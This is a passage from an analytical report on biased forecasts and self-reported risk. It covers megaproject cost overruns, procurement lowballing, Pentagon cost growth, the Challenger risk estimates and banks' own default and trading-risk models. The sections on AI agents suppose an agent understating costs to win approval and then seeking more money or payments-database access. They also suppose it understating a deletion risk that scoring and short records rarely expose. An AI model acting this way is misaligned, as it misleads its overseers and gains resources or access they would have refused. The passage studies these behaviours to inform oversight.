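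Distinguishing deception from optimism requires knowing whether the forecaster privately expected a higher cost. The British planner who knew the real costs did expect one, but for most of the 258 projects nobody knows what the forecaster expected. Flyvbjerg's own position has softened, and *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) describes delusion and deception as complementary explanations.

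### Overruns from honest, unbiased forecasts

Both explanations assume that the forecasts were too low when the forecasters made them. That assumption is not needed to explain the record, because selection alone can produce overruns, as *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed. In the earlier example, all five plans would cost the same. Real plans differ in cost, so the plan that looks cheapest looks that way partly because it is cheaper.

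Suppose a city compares five plans for a tram line and picks the one with the lowest cost forecast. True costs of such plans are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 (in millions) and a standard deviation of 20. Errors in honest forecasts are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation.

1. The forecasts vary more than the true costs, because they contain the errors as well. Their standard deviation is √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3.
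2. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest forecast therefore averages 100 − 1.163 × 28.3, or about 67.
3. Half of the variance in the forecasts comes from real differences in cost and half from errors. On average, then, half of the winning plan's apparent saving of 33 is real, and its true cost averages about 84.

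The city budgets 67 and pays 84, an overrun of about 25%, although nobody lied or was optimistic. The winning plan costs more than its forecast five times in six, so an overrun in 86% of projects is not, by itself, evidence of bias.

With more plans to choose from, the overrun grows:

| Plans compared | Average lowest forecast | Average true cost of that plan | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
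| 2 | 84 | 92 | 9% |
| 5 | 67 | 84 | 25% |
| 10 | 56 | 78 | 39% |
| 20 | 47 | 74 | 56% |

The city still gains from comparing plans. With five, it pays 84 instead of the 100 that a plan chosen at random would cost, and with twenty it pays 74. Its only mistake is to underestimate the cost of the chosen plan. More accurate forecasts would reduce the overrun quickly. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, the overrun with five plans would be about 7%.

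Large real differences between the options also reduce the disappointment, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. When all three were equally good, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The average shortfall was 0.54 when each option was better than the next by one such standard deviation, and 0.21 when the gap was two. The last two figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The 2006 paper had reported them as 0.22 and 0.05, which overstated how much real differences reduce the effect.

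The remedy is to move each forecast towards the average before using it, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected forecast = average + w × (forecast − average),

where w is the variance of the true costs divided by the variance of the forecasts. Here w is 400/800, or one half, so the city should read a forecast of 67 as 84. That removes the expected overrun. It does not change which plan wins, because every forecast moves by the same proportion.

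Correcting the forecasts can change which plan looks cheapest when some forecasts are less accurate than others. Suppose a quick sketch puts one plan at 70, with an error of 40, and a detailed study puts another at 80, with an error of 10. For the sketch, w is 400/2,000, which gives a corrected forecast of 94. For the study, w is 400/500, which gives 84, so the plan that first looked more expensive is the better choice. To make the correction, the city has to know the average cost of such plans and how far past forecasts missed, which it can learn only from completed projects.

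Selection also makes lowballing more rewarding. If four of the five promoters forecast honestly and the fifth takes 20 off its forecast, the fifth wins about 40% of the time instead of 20%. The city then sees a single overrun caused by both selection and lowballing, and shrinkage based on honest forecasts would correct only for selection.

### How much of the record selection can explain

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used this point against the 2002 argument. They proved that if better forecasts make approval more likely, approved projects will disappoint on average, even when forecasts across all candidate projects are unbiased. The result holds even if politics or chance also affects the decision, as long as the forecasts have some influence. So the first step in the argument that forecasters lie, that honest errors would fall evenly on both sides,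 fails for any sample made up only of approved projects.

They also proved that a stricter threshold increases the average disappointment. That complicates the remedy in the last section, where the engineer raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 to offset deliberate exaggeration. If the forecasts also contain honest errors, the plans that pass a higher threshold will have more favourable errors on average. Those plans may well be better, but they will fall further short of their forecasts.

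Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect of selection using 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 schemes with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected schemes' costs were about 15% above forecast. When it was 50%, the overrun was about 30%. When only one scheme in ten was selected and the standard deviation was 40%, costs exceeded the forecast by almost 40%, and forecasts of benefits were almost 30% too high. A survey of 21 studies of real projects had found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection alone can produce overruns of the observed size.

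The simulations allow only a rough estimate of how much selection contributed to the actual overruns. Overruns on roads had a standard deviation of about 30%. In the simulation, errors of that size produced an overrun of 15%, not far below the 20% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. For rail, the standard deviation was 38%, which would suggest an overrun of about 20%, less than half of the actual 45%. The comparison is crude because the spread among completed projects is not the same as the spread of errors among all candidates, and nobody knows how many rail schemes governments rejected for each one they built. It still suggests that selection could account for most of the overrun on roads, but that the overrun on rail had other causes too.

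Rail passenger forecasts support the same conclusion. They averaged about twice the actual traffic, a far larger gap than any in the Swedish simulations. Unbiased forecasts could miss by that much only if the errors were enormous, the competition very tough, or both.

Deception and selection both predict larger cost overruns for rail than for roads, so the gap between rail and roads does not show which explanation is right. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that roads do better because American highway money mostly follows a formula, while rail projects have to win grants or votes. Competition gives promoters a motive to understate costs, but it also means that more projects are rejected, which strengthens the selection effect.

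Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that uses only completed projects. If selection is at work and forecast errors simply add to the true payoff, approved projects with higher actual payoffs should fall short of their forecasts by less. This pattern could reveal selection but could not rule out deception, because it would look the same if every promoter had also exaggerated by a fixed amount. Eliasson and Fosgerau write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

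We could separate the explanations if we knew what the projects that governments rejected would have cost. If forecasts were unbiased across all candidates, the rejected projects would have cost less than forecast on average. Rejected railways don't get built, so their actual costs are unknown, but a company can at least try an agent's rejected plans on a copy of its system.

By the same mathematics, the projects that look best on paper have larger forecast errors than average. If the forecasts are honest, though, these projects are also better than average, as the tram line that cost 84 instead of 100 was. In the Swedish simulations, the selected schemes had much higher ratios of benefits to costs than a random choice, even with very noisy forecasts. This qualifies Flyvbjerg's 2005 claim that competition between flattering forecasts leads to the "survival of the unfittest" because the projects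 that look best on paper have the largest errors. Competition favours the worst projects only if their promoters exaggerate by more than enough to hide how bad they are.

### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) made a broader attack in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They argued that the choice between error and lie is a false dichotomy that ignores how large projects come about, with changing designs and many contributors. They also considered the sample too small and unrepresentative. They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overrun, and that the agreed contract price would be a better baseline. Against the claim that nine in ten projects overrun, they cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had found that most projects came in close to their announced costs.

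The reply from Flyvbjerg and colleagues is strongest on the numbers. They agreed that the contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors, but noted that it does not exist yet when a government decides whether to build. They also pointed out that the Grattan researchers, who studied Australian projects, had no early cost data for 68% of them and assumed that those projects had no early overruns. The researchers had also removed 56 of the 542 projects in their main dataset as outliers. In a set of 51 projects that the researchers had compiled by hand, 65% had cost overruns and the average overrun was 52%. An earlier study by Love himself had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract price.

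The reply is weaker on causes. It repeats the argument that honest errors would be close to random, although Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown five years earlier that this argument is invalid. It also denies that a choice between error and lie was ever offered. Yet the 2002 paper had rejected optimism as a primary cause and concluded that lying best explained the underestimates, so Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had grounds for their complaint.

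The two sides also disagree about changes of scope. When Los Angeles built its Blue Line light railway, it added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences at substantial cost. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui count changes like these among the main causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that planners know such changes are coming and leave them out anyway, so the estimate was too low before the scope changed. Which explanation is right depends on the change. The forecast should have included safe crossings if the railway was always going to need them, but the forecaster has not made a mistake if a city decides halfway through that it wants a larger station.

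Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the exchange in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, arguing that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on methodological artefacts. Flyvbjerg's group published a second reply. The size of the overruns remains better established than any single explanation for them.

### High Speed 2

Britain's High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway under construction between London and the West Midlands, shows how hard it is to assign causes even with official inquiries. When the government approved construction in 2020, it set aside £44.6 billion in 2019 prices for this first phase. By early 2024, HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line, estimated £49 billion to £57 billion in the same prices. That is an overrun of 10% to 28% with years of work still to do, and it would be much larger measured from the budgets of the early 2010s.

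In June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament that she saw no way for HS2 trains to be running by 2033, the target at the time. The government published two assessments of the project the same day. In one, Mark Wild, HS2 Ltd's chief executive, wrote that construction had begun too soon, before the designs were stable, and that the cost and schedule estimates had been optimistic from the start, with too little provision for risk. In the other, James Stewart, who had reviewed the project's governance, described political pressure to keep it moving before the design was mature enough to price.

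Wild found that HS2 Ltd's forecasts were already too low when it made them, which selection among unbiased forecasts would not explain. Stewart described the kind of pressure that Wachs's planners had faced. But pressure can discourage sincere people from looking for bad news, as well as lead people who know the real figure to hold it back. An optimistic estimate with a small allowance for risk looks the same in either case.

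### Whether underestimates can do good

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that honest forecasts could cause a loss by stopping projects like these. *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967) argues that people underestimate a project's difficulties but also underestimate their own ability to solve them. The two mistakes offset each other, so people begin worthwhile projects that they would have refused if they had foreseen only the difficulties. One of his examples was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that ran on local bamboo. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found other supplies and began to try faster-growing plants, and the mill survived.

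Hirschman drew on eleven projects. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested his idea on the set of 2,062 projects. If Hirschman had described the usual case, benefits would typically exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. That happened in only about one project in five. In the others, unexpected benefits did not make up for the unforeseen difficulties.

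The test shows that ingenuity rarely makes up for a cost overrun, but not that most of the projects were mistakes. Suppose a project is forecast to return $2 in benefits for every $1 of cost, and then costs 40% more and delivers 10% less. It still returns about $1.29 per dollar. A project forecast to return $1.20 would return only $0.77 after the same surprises. Underestimates therefore do the most harm to decisions about projects near the approval threshold, whose promoters also gain the most from skewing a forecast. The sample also excludes the projects that honest forecasts prevented, which are the ones Hirschman worried about.

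Some planners told Wachs that low estimates save public money, because contractors spend whatever the budget allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that a false estimate can displace a better project or start one that should never have begun, which wastes more than the low budget saves during construction. The planners' argument also treats the forecast and the builders' budget as a single figure, though they can be set separately. A government can base its decision on a forecast of 140 and give the builders a budget of 100, with the other 40 held in reserve.

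## Low bids and later price increases in procurement

In procurement, the supplier that sets the price also does the work, whereas a promoter who understates the cost of a railway usually leaves its construction to someone else. Because the supplier can ask for more money once work has begun, bidding below cost can be profitable.

### How a low bid pays off

1. The supplier expects the contract to change after the award, and bids less than the work will cost.
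2. The buyer compares prices and picks the lowest.
3. Once work begins, the supplier becomes expensive to replace. A new one would have to learn the site and take responsibility for someone else's half-built work, while the buyer waits. Economists call this lock-in.
4. Something in the contract needs changing. The other bidders have gone, so the supplier can charge almost as much as it would cost the buyer to replace it.

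Suppose a city wants a bridge repaired. Alder can do the work for $10 million and Birch for $10.5 million. Both notice that the drawings are incomplete. Alder expects to profit by $0.2 million from the resulting changes, and Birch, which is better at pressing claims, expects $1.5 million. Alder can therefore bid as low as $9.8 million without losing money, and Birch as low as $9 million. Birch wins with a bid just under $9.8 million and collects about $11.3 million, plus the cost of any extra work. If neither firm could profit from changes, Alder would win at just under $10.5 million. The city therefore pays about $0.8 million more, and $0.5 million of that is waste because the less efficient firm did the work.

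The harm to the city comes from the difference between the two firms. If both expected $1.5 million in profit from changes, Alder would win at just under $9 million and collect $10.5 million in total. The city would pay the same as if changes brought no profit, because competition would lead the firms to lower their bids by the profit they expected. But the bid would still be a bad forecast of the final price. If the repair were worth $10 million, the city would approve it at $9 million and then pay $10.5 million.

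### Highway contracts in California

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) looks for this behaviour in 414 paving contracts that Caltrans, California's transport department, awarded in 1999 and 2000. Caltrans lists the items a job needs, with estimated quantities. Contractors bid a unit price for each item, and the lowest total wins. Caltrans then pays for the quantities actually used, plus negotiated sums for changes.

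A contractor who spots a mistake in Caltrans's quantity estimates can exploit it by raising the prices of items whose quantities are underestimated and lowering the prices of the others. The table shows an example from the paper, in which the contractor expects to lay 30,000 tons of asphalt and 7,000 square yards of sidewalk.

| Item | Caltrans's estimate | Ordinary unit price | Skewed unit price |
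|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 25,000 tons | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk | 10,000 square yards | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Total bid** | | **$715,250** | **$715,250** |
| **Payment for the quantities used** | | **$813,250** | **$833,250** |

The skewed bid brings in $20,000 more with the same chance of winning. Yet contractors skewed their bids very little. When an item overran by 10%, its unit price was only about 0.3% higher. Caltrans can reject lopsided bids and renegotiate the unit price of an item that overruns by more than 25%.

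Final payments exceeded winning bids by an average of $155,000, or about 5% of Caltrans's cost estimate. To test whether contractors had bid low because they expected this extra money, Bajari and colleagues compared bids with later changes. If changes were pure profit, bids should fall by a dollar for each dollar that contractors expected from changes. For some kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for each expected dollar. The researchers' explanation is that changes cost contractors more than they bring in, because crews have to stop and reorganise, and the two sides argue over payment. In the published version of the study, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated these costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the contractors' profit margins.

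Californian paving contractors who expected changes tended to bid higher, the opposite of what Birch did. This result assumes that contractors foresaw the changes correctly. It also comes from a competitive market in which the buyer has detailed rules for pricing changes, and a buyer without such rules may fare worse.

Incomplete specifications can apparently cause large overruns even when no bidder lowballs. Bajari and colleagues cite the Big Dig, a highway project in Boston, where 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts led to $1.6 billion in overruns. The *Boston Globe* traced about $1.1 billion of that to deficient designs, though responsibility remained in dispute. Bidders may still share the blame when a design is poor, since they can notice a gap in the drawings and keep quiet about it.

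### Turin's switch to the lowest price

The evidence from Italy is less favourable to suppliers. After unreliable contractors had repeatedly bid too low, Italy adopted an unusual rule for smaller public works. An algorithm excluded the lowest prices and gave the contract to a bidder nearer the average, which made winning partly a matter of chance. In January 2003, after a collusion scandal, the city of Turin went back to choosing the lowest price it considered reliable, and the surrounding county did the same two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other authorities from following until 2006.

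In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2013) used that delay to measure the effect of choosing the lowest price. He compared the change in Turin's results with the change over the same period at similar authorities that had kept the old rule. The contracts were mostly simple road jobs worth between €300,000 and €5 million.

| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
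|---|---|---|
| Reduction in winning price (% of the maximum price) | 12 to 14 | about 8 |
| Increase in cost overrun (% of the maximum price) | 4 to 7 | about a third of the city's |
| Increase in delay (% of contract time) | 19 to 39 | about a third of the city's |
| Extra days to award the contract | 24 to 34 | 35 to 59 |

The city saved about 13% of the maximum price when it awarded a contract but then lost about 6% to overruns, so it kept roughly half of the saving. Italian rules allowed extra payments only in exceptional cases. Decarolis suggests that authorities paid anyway because they were locked in. Penalties for delay were small, and authorities rarely enforced them.

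The county's effects on overruns and delays were too small to distinguish from chance. It saved less than the city at the start but lost less later, so its net saving was about 6%, close to the city's 7%, and its delays were much shorter. Decarolis thinks this may be because county officials spent longer checking whether low bids were realistic. But the county also had a smaller budget and depended on transfers from the state, so it had less money to give a contractor who asked for more. With only two authorities to compare, the data cannot show which of these mattered.

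Several mechanisms could explain the city's results. Choosing the lowest price favours firms that would lose little money by abandoning a contract. Such a firm can bid less than the job will cost if problems arise, then threaten to quit unless the city pays more. Firms may also win by planning to skimp on precautions that the contract does not specify. Or the winner may have underestimated the cost by mistake.

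### The winner's curse

When a firm wins a contract because it honestly underestimated the cost, the mistake is called the winner's curse. It comes from the same selection effect, but here the loss falls first on the supplier. Suppose a job would cost any of five firms $10 million. Each firm makes an unbiased estimate, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and adds $0.5 million for profit. The lowest of the five estimates averages about $8.8 million, so the winning bid averages about $9.3 million and the winner loses almost $0.7 million on average. To earn the intended profit, each firm would have to add another $1.2 million to its bid. With ten bidders, the extra amount would be $1.5 million, because the lowest of ten estimates is further below the true cost on average.

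A firm that discovers such a loss halfway through a contract has as much reason to press for extra payments as one that planned to from the start. On a single contract, the buyer sees the same low bid and the same claims either way. Over many contracts, however, firms that keep losing money learn to add a larger margin or go out of business, so the winner's curse should fade with experience, while planned lowballing should persist for as long as it is profitable.

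Decarolis notes that the winner's curse is most likely with inexperienced firms or complex contracts. The curse is a weaker explanation in Turin because the road repairs were simple, although bidders had little practice with the new rule for contracts of that size. A buyer could help honest bidders avoid the curse by providing better drawings and sharing cost data, but a firm that intends to recover its losses through contract changes would bid low anyway.

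### Weapons programmes and tight budgets

In weapons programmes, the buyer's own officials have a reason to understate costs. The manager's office for each major US programme estimates its cost before a senior official approves full development. The programme then competes with others for its military service's budget. David McNicol, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, studied whether that competition affects the estimates.

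*Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (McNicol, 2022) compares 156 completed programmes by the state of the defence budget when they won approval. It measures growth in cost per unit, including development, adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number bought. Costs grew by an average of 46% for programmes approved in the tight years from 1965 to 1980, against 18% for those approved in the generous years from 1981 to 1986. In the next cycle, growth was 37% for programmes approved from 1987 to 2002 and 2% for those approved from 2003 to 2009.

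Forecasting a new weapon's cost is hard in any year, but that alone doesn't explain why the errors would depend on the budget. The Pentagon prepared and reviewed its estimates in much the same way whether budgets were tight or generous. The reward for a low estimate changed, largely because of outside events. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the attacks of September 11 began the two generous periods. Comparing tight and generous periods is therefore a rough test of whether an agent's forecast changes when approval depends on it.

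McNicol also describes how a manager can lower an estimate without changing the weapon. The manager can assume a lower weight for an aircraft (weight is used to predict cost), larger annual orders than future budgets will allow, or large savings from new design software. An independent office in the Pentagon made its own estimates, but approvers sometimes accepted the low figures despite credible evidence against them. When budgets were tight, their alternatives were to cancel programmes, delay them or settle for less capable weapons. Some officials also saw little harm in cost growth, reasoning that paying for a weapon in instalments does not make it more expensive. McNicol disagrees because the services usually cover an overrun by buying fewer units a year, and slower production raises the cost of each unit.

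McNicol found that programmes approved when budgets were generous had 22.7 percentage points less cost growth, after adjusting for policy changes, programme priority and the years spent in each budget climate. High-priority programmes, which face less competition for money, had 16.2 points less cost growth than others. Both results are suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07 for each). An earlier McNicol study of 151 programmes also found that the budget climate had a large effect, but the two samples overlap heavily, so it adds little independent support.

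Low estimates caused only part of the growth. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses raised the possibility that programmes approved in lean years gained capabilities later, when money was easier to get. McNicol's results fit that account. Each year a programme spent in a generous funding climate after approval added 3.7 points of cost growth, compared with 0.6 points for a year in a tight one. Orders from senior officials, such as instructions to use a particular type of contract, also contributed to the growth in about a quarter of the programmes whose costs rose by 50% or more. McNicol estimates that unrealistic starting figures account for just under a third of the growth in programmes approved in tight periods since 1970. In older Pentagon data, the share is a little over half.

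The 2% figure probably overstates the contrast. Programmes in the sample typically took 13 years to complete, and the data end in 2016, so programmes approved from 2003 to 2009 were included only if they finished fairly quickly. The selection effect may also have contributed to the contrast, since approved programmes fall further short of expectations when selection is stricter. The sample contains about 3.5 approvals a year from each climate, which gives no sign of stricter selection in lean years, but nobody knows how many proposals were competing.

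An article in *Defense Acquisition Magazine* (2025) warns that tight budgets still encourage optimistic projections that help to secure funding. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the most expensive programmes have consistently exceeded their estimates since 1990. It also criticises a budget process that makes programmes secure long-term funding before the military knows what it needs.

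GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, reports that the estimated cost of the major programmes GAO had also assessed a year earlier rose by $51.8 billion, about 2% of a weapons portfolio worth more than $2.4 trillion. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, estimates rose for 46, by a total of $122 billion, and fell for 16, by a total of $47 billion. These figures are a poor measure of forecast error because they include the effects of decisions to buy more or less. One of the largest increases came from a decision to buy more aircraft carriers, and the estimated cost of the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle fell by 62% because the Army cancelled it.

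### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent can put an approver in the same position as a buyer with a half-built bridge. Suppose a software clean-up is worth $60 to a company if the agent finishes it and nothing if it doesn't. The agent forecasts a cost of $40, gets approval, spends the $40 and then reports that it needs another $30. The first $40 can't be recovered, so the approver should compare the $30 with the $60 and approve the request. The company pays $70 for something worth $60, although each approval was reasonable given the figures at the time. If the agent had honestly forecast $70, the approver would have refused.

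Requests for permissions can work the same way. An agent with approval to convert the customer table may report halfway through that it also needs write access to the payments database. An engineer who would have refused this access at the start now has to weigh granting it against leaving the customer records in two incompatible formats.

Lock-in is often weaker with agents than in construction, because an agent may be cheap to replace. The engineer can start a different agent in the same folder and have it read the code and the unfinished changes. If the new agent can finish the clean-up for $20, the company doesn't have to pay the first one $30, provided the engineer has some reason to trust the $20 estimate. But if the first agent has already deleted the original table, switching doesn't help much, because the company has to get the work finished whichever agent it uses.

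The motive differs too. Birch bids low because it expects to profit from the changes, whereas an agent may gain nothing from spending another $30 and so have no reason to invent extra work. (A vendor that charges by usage does gain.) But Birch won't want to bid below $9 million, because it would expect to lose money. An agent that bears none of the cost has no such reason to avoid a very low forecast, and could say $5 instead of $40 if that would win approval. This makes it more like a Pentagon programme manager than a contractor, since the managers did not profit from the overruns either but wanted their programmes funded.

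## Self-reported risk and side effects

An understated risk can go unnoticed for years, because most risky plans go well and a successful run looks the same whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A weapon's true cost, by contrast, comes out eventually because someone has to pay it, however low the estimate was.

### How long a false risk figure can last

Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve a nightly job that deletes old customer records. Each run saves the company $500, but if a run deletes live records, the company also has to spend $100,000 restoring them. The agent puts that risk at 1 in 1,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100. The engineer approves the job because the agent's figure gives an expected gain of $400 per run, when the true figure gives an expected loss of $500.

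After 30 nights, there is a 74% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the company has saved $15,000 and the agent has a perfect record. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For a harm with a small probability p per run, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/p. Checking an ordinary success rate takes far fewer. By contrast, an agent that forecasts a cost of $40 and spends $70 is visibly wrong after one run.

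Even when a harm occurs, it may not show that the agent understated the risk. If the risk really were 1 in 1,000 per run, 26% of 300-run series would still contain at least one harm.

| Harms in 300 runs | Chance if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| One | 22% | 15% |
| Two or more | 4% | 80% |

A single harm in 300 runs slightly favors the agent's figure, since a risk of 1 in 100 should have produced about three. The engineer needs a second harm to be fairly sure that the figure was too low, and by then the two harms have cost the company $200,000.

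Scoring the forecasts does little to discourage this kind of understatement. The agent understated the risk tenfold, but its forecast was off by only 0.009, so the expected Brier penalty is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. Overstating the search index's chance of success by 0.3 led to a penalty of 0.09, more than a thousand times as large.

A vendor whose agent does the same job for a hundred companies could collect 300 runs in three nights. That would work only if the companies reported any harms and the risk was similar at each company.

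### The Space Shuttle

NASA could not pool its risk estimates in this way, because it had only one kind of shuttle and flew it a few times a year. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

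Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The previous 24 had all returned, but that would have had a 79% chance of happening even if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 on each flight. So the clean record was almost no help in choosing between two estimates of the risk that differed a thousandfold.

NASA had evidence of the danger before the Challenger disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, the same seals that failed on Challenger. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the seals. Managers had treated each near miss as a success because the shuttle returned safely.

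Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's reliability in order to keep its funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they were hardly communicating with their own engineers. Not every engineer gave a high figure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000.

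The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011. A second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003, making the loss rate about 1 in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 throughout, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was close and the managers' was far too low, but this became clear only after an accident.

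### Banks whose estimates set their own capital

Banks forecast the risk of thousands of loans a year, so researchers can detect much smaller distortions. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, a large bank could use its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of default in the next year, once its supervisor had approved the model. A lower estimate then meant a lower capital requirement.

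Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this staggered approval to compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. At one bank, the firm's loan was in a portfolio that had already moved to the new system, so the estimate affected the bank's capital. At the other, the portfolio was still waiting for approval, and the estimate had no such effect.

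For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined capital requirements. At the median default probability of 0.38%, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks did not regard the loans as safer. If the 45 German banks with approved models had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for those loans, an increase of 76%.

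This comparison is close, though not identical, to asking an AI agent for the same forecast with and without approval at stake. Banks had to show that a model worked before they could use it to calculate capital requirements, so they had a separate reason to make accurate estimates for the portfolios awaiting approval. Part of the gap may reflect this extra care.

The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about fraud, and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

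The incentive should be strongest at banks that are short of capital. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this with large American loans that several banks had funded together. They compared the estimates of default risk that fifteen banks reported between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave estimates that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, compared with a median estimate of 0.70%.

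The pattern also appeared within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, and it was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about which there is more public information and less room for judgement. Both findings suggest that low-capital banks weren't just more relaxed about risk. Their risk estimates also explained less of the variation in interest rates on their loans, so the estimates left out information that the banks were apparently using to set prices. The study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so it can't show which were right.

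Disagreement between risk estimates is weak evidence of bias on its own. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the others'.

More recent European figures look better. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) examined EU banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. On average, the reported default probabilities were 1.5 times the actual default rates, so the banks as a group overstated the risk. But some banks understated it. At the tenth percentile, the reported probability was about half the actual rate.

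The standard statistical test, which treats each default as independent, flags 16.7% of the lending as having default-risk estimates that were too low. But defaults tend to cluster in bad years, so even an accurate estimate will sometimes look much too low. After allowing for this, Casellina and colleagues put the share at about 3%.

The European study's results don't overturn the German ones. Regulators want the estimates to reflect a long-run average, which should exceed the default rate in good years, and the study had no comparison group whose estimates did not affect capital. But it does show that self-reported risk need not be too low overall. The share of underestimates also fell over the period, which the researchers think is probably due to better data and larger safety margins.

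### Trading losses and the Basel backtest

Trading gives much faster feedback than lending, since a bank knows every evening whether it made or lost money. Banks that model their own trading risk report a value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. A bank that reports $50 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Supervisors compare past forecasts with results by counting these days, called exceptions, in a process known as a backtest.

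The rules come from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into three zones by their exceptions over 250 days:

- **Green, up to four exceptions.** The supervisor takes no action.
- **Yellow, five to nine.** The bank normally has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. The original rules multiplied value-at-risk by three to set the capital requirement, and raised the multiplier to between 3.4 and 3.85 in this zone.
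- **Red, ten or more.** The supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and raises the multiplier to four.

The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, calls the middle zone amber and raises a multiplier of 1.5 to as much as 2. It also tests individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses the right to use its own model.

The zone probabilities below show how well the count detects an understated risk. They follow from the error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The second column assumes that trading results are normally distributed.

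| Days the reported loss really covers | Understatement of the loss | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | none | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 12% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 19% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in any year by bad luck, while a model that understates the loss by 12% has a 44% chance of staying there. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so the Basel Committee chose a middle zone in which the bank has to explain itself.

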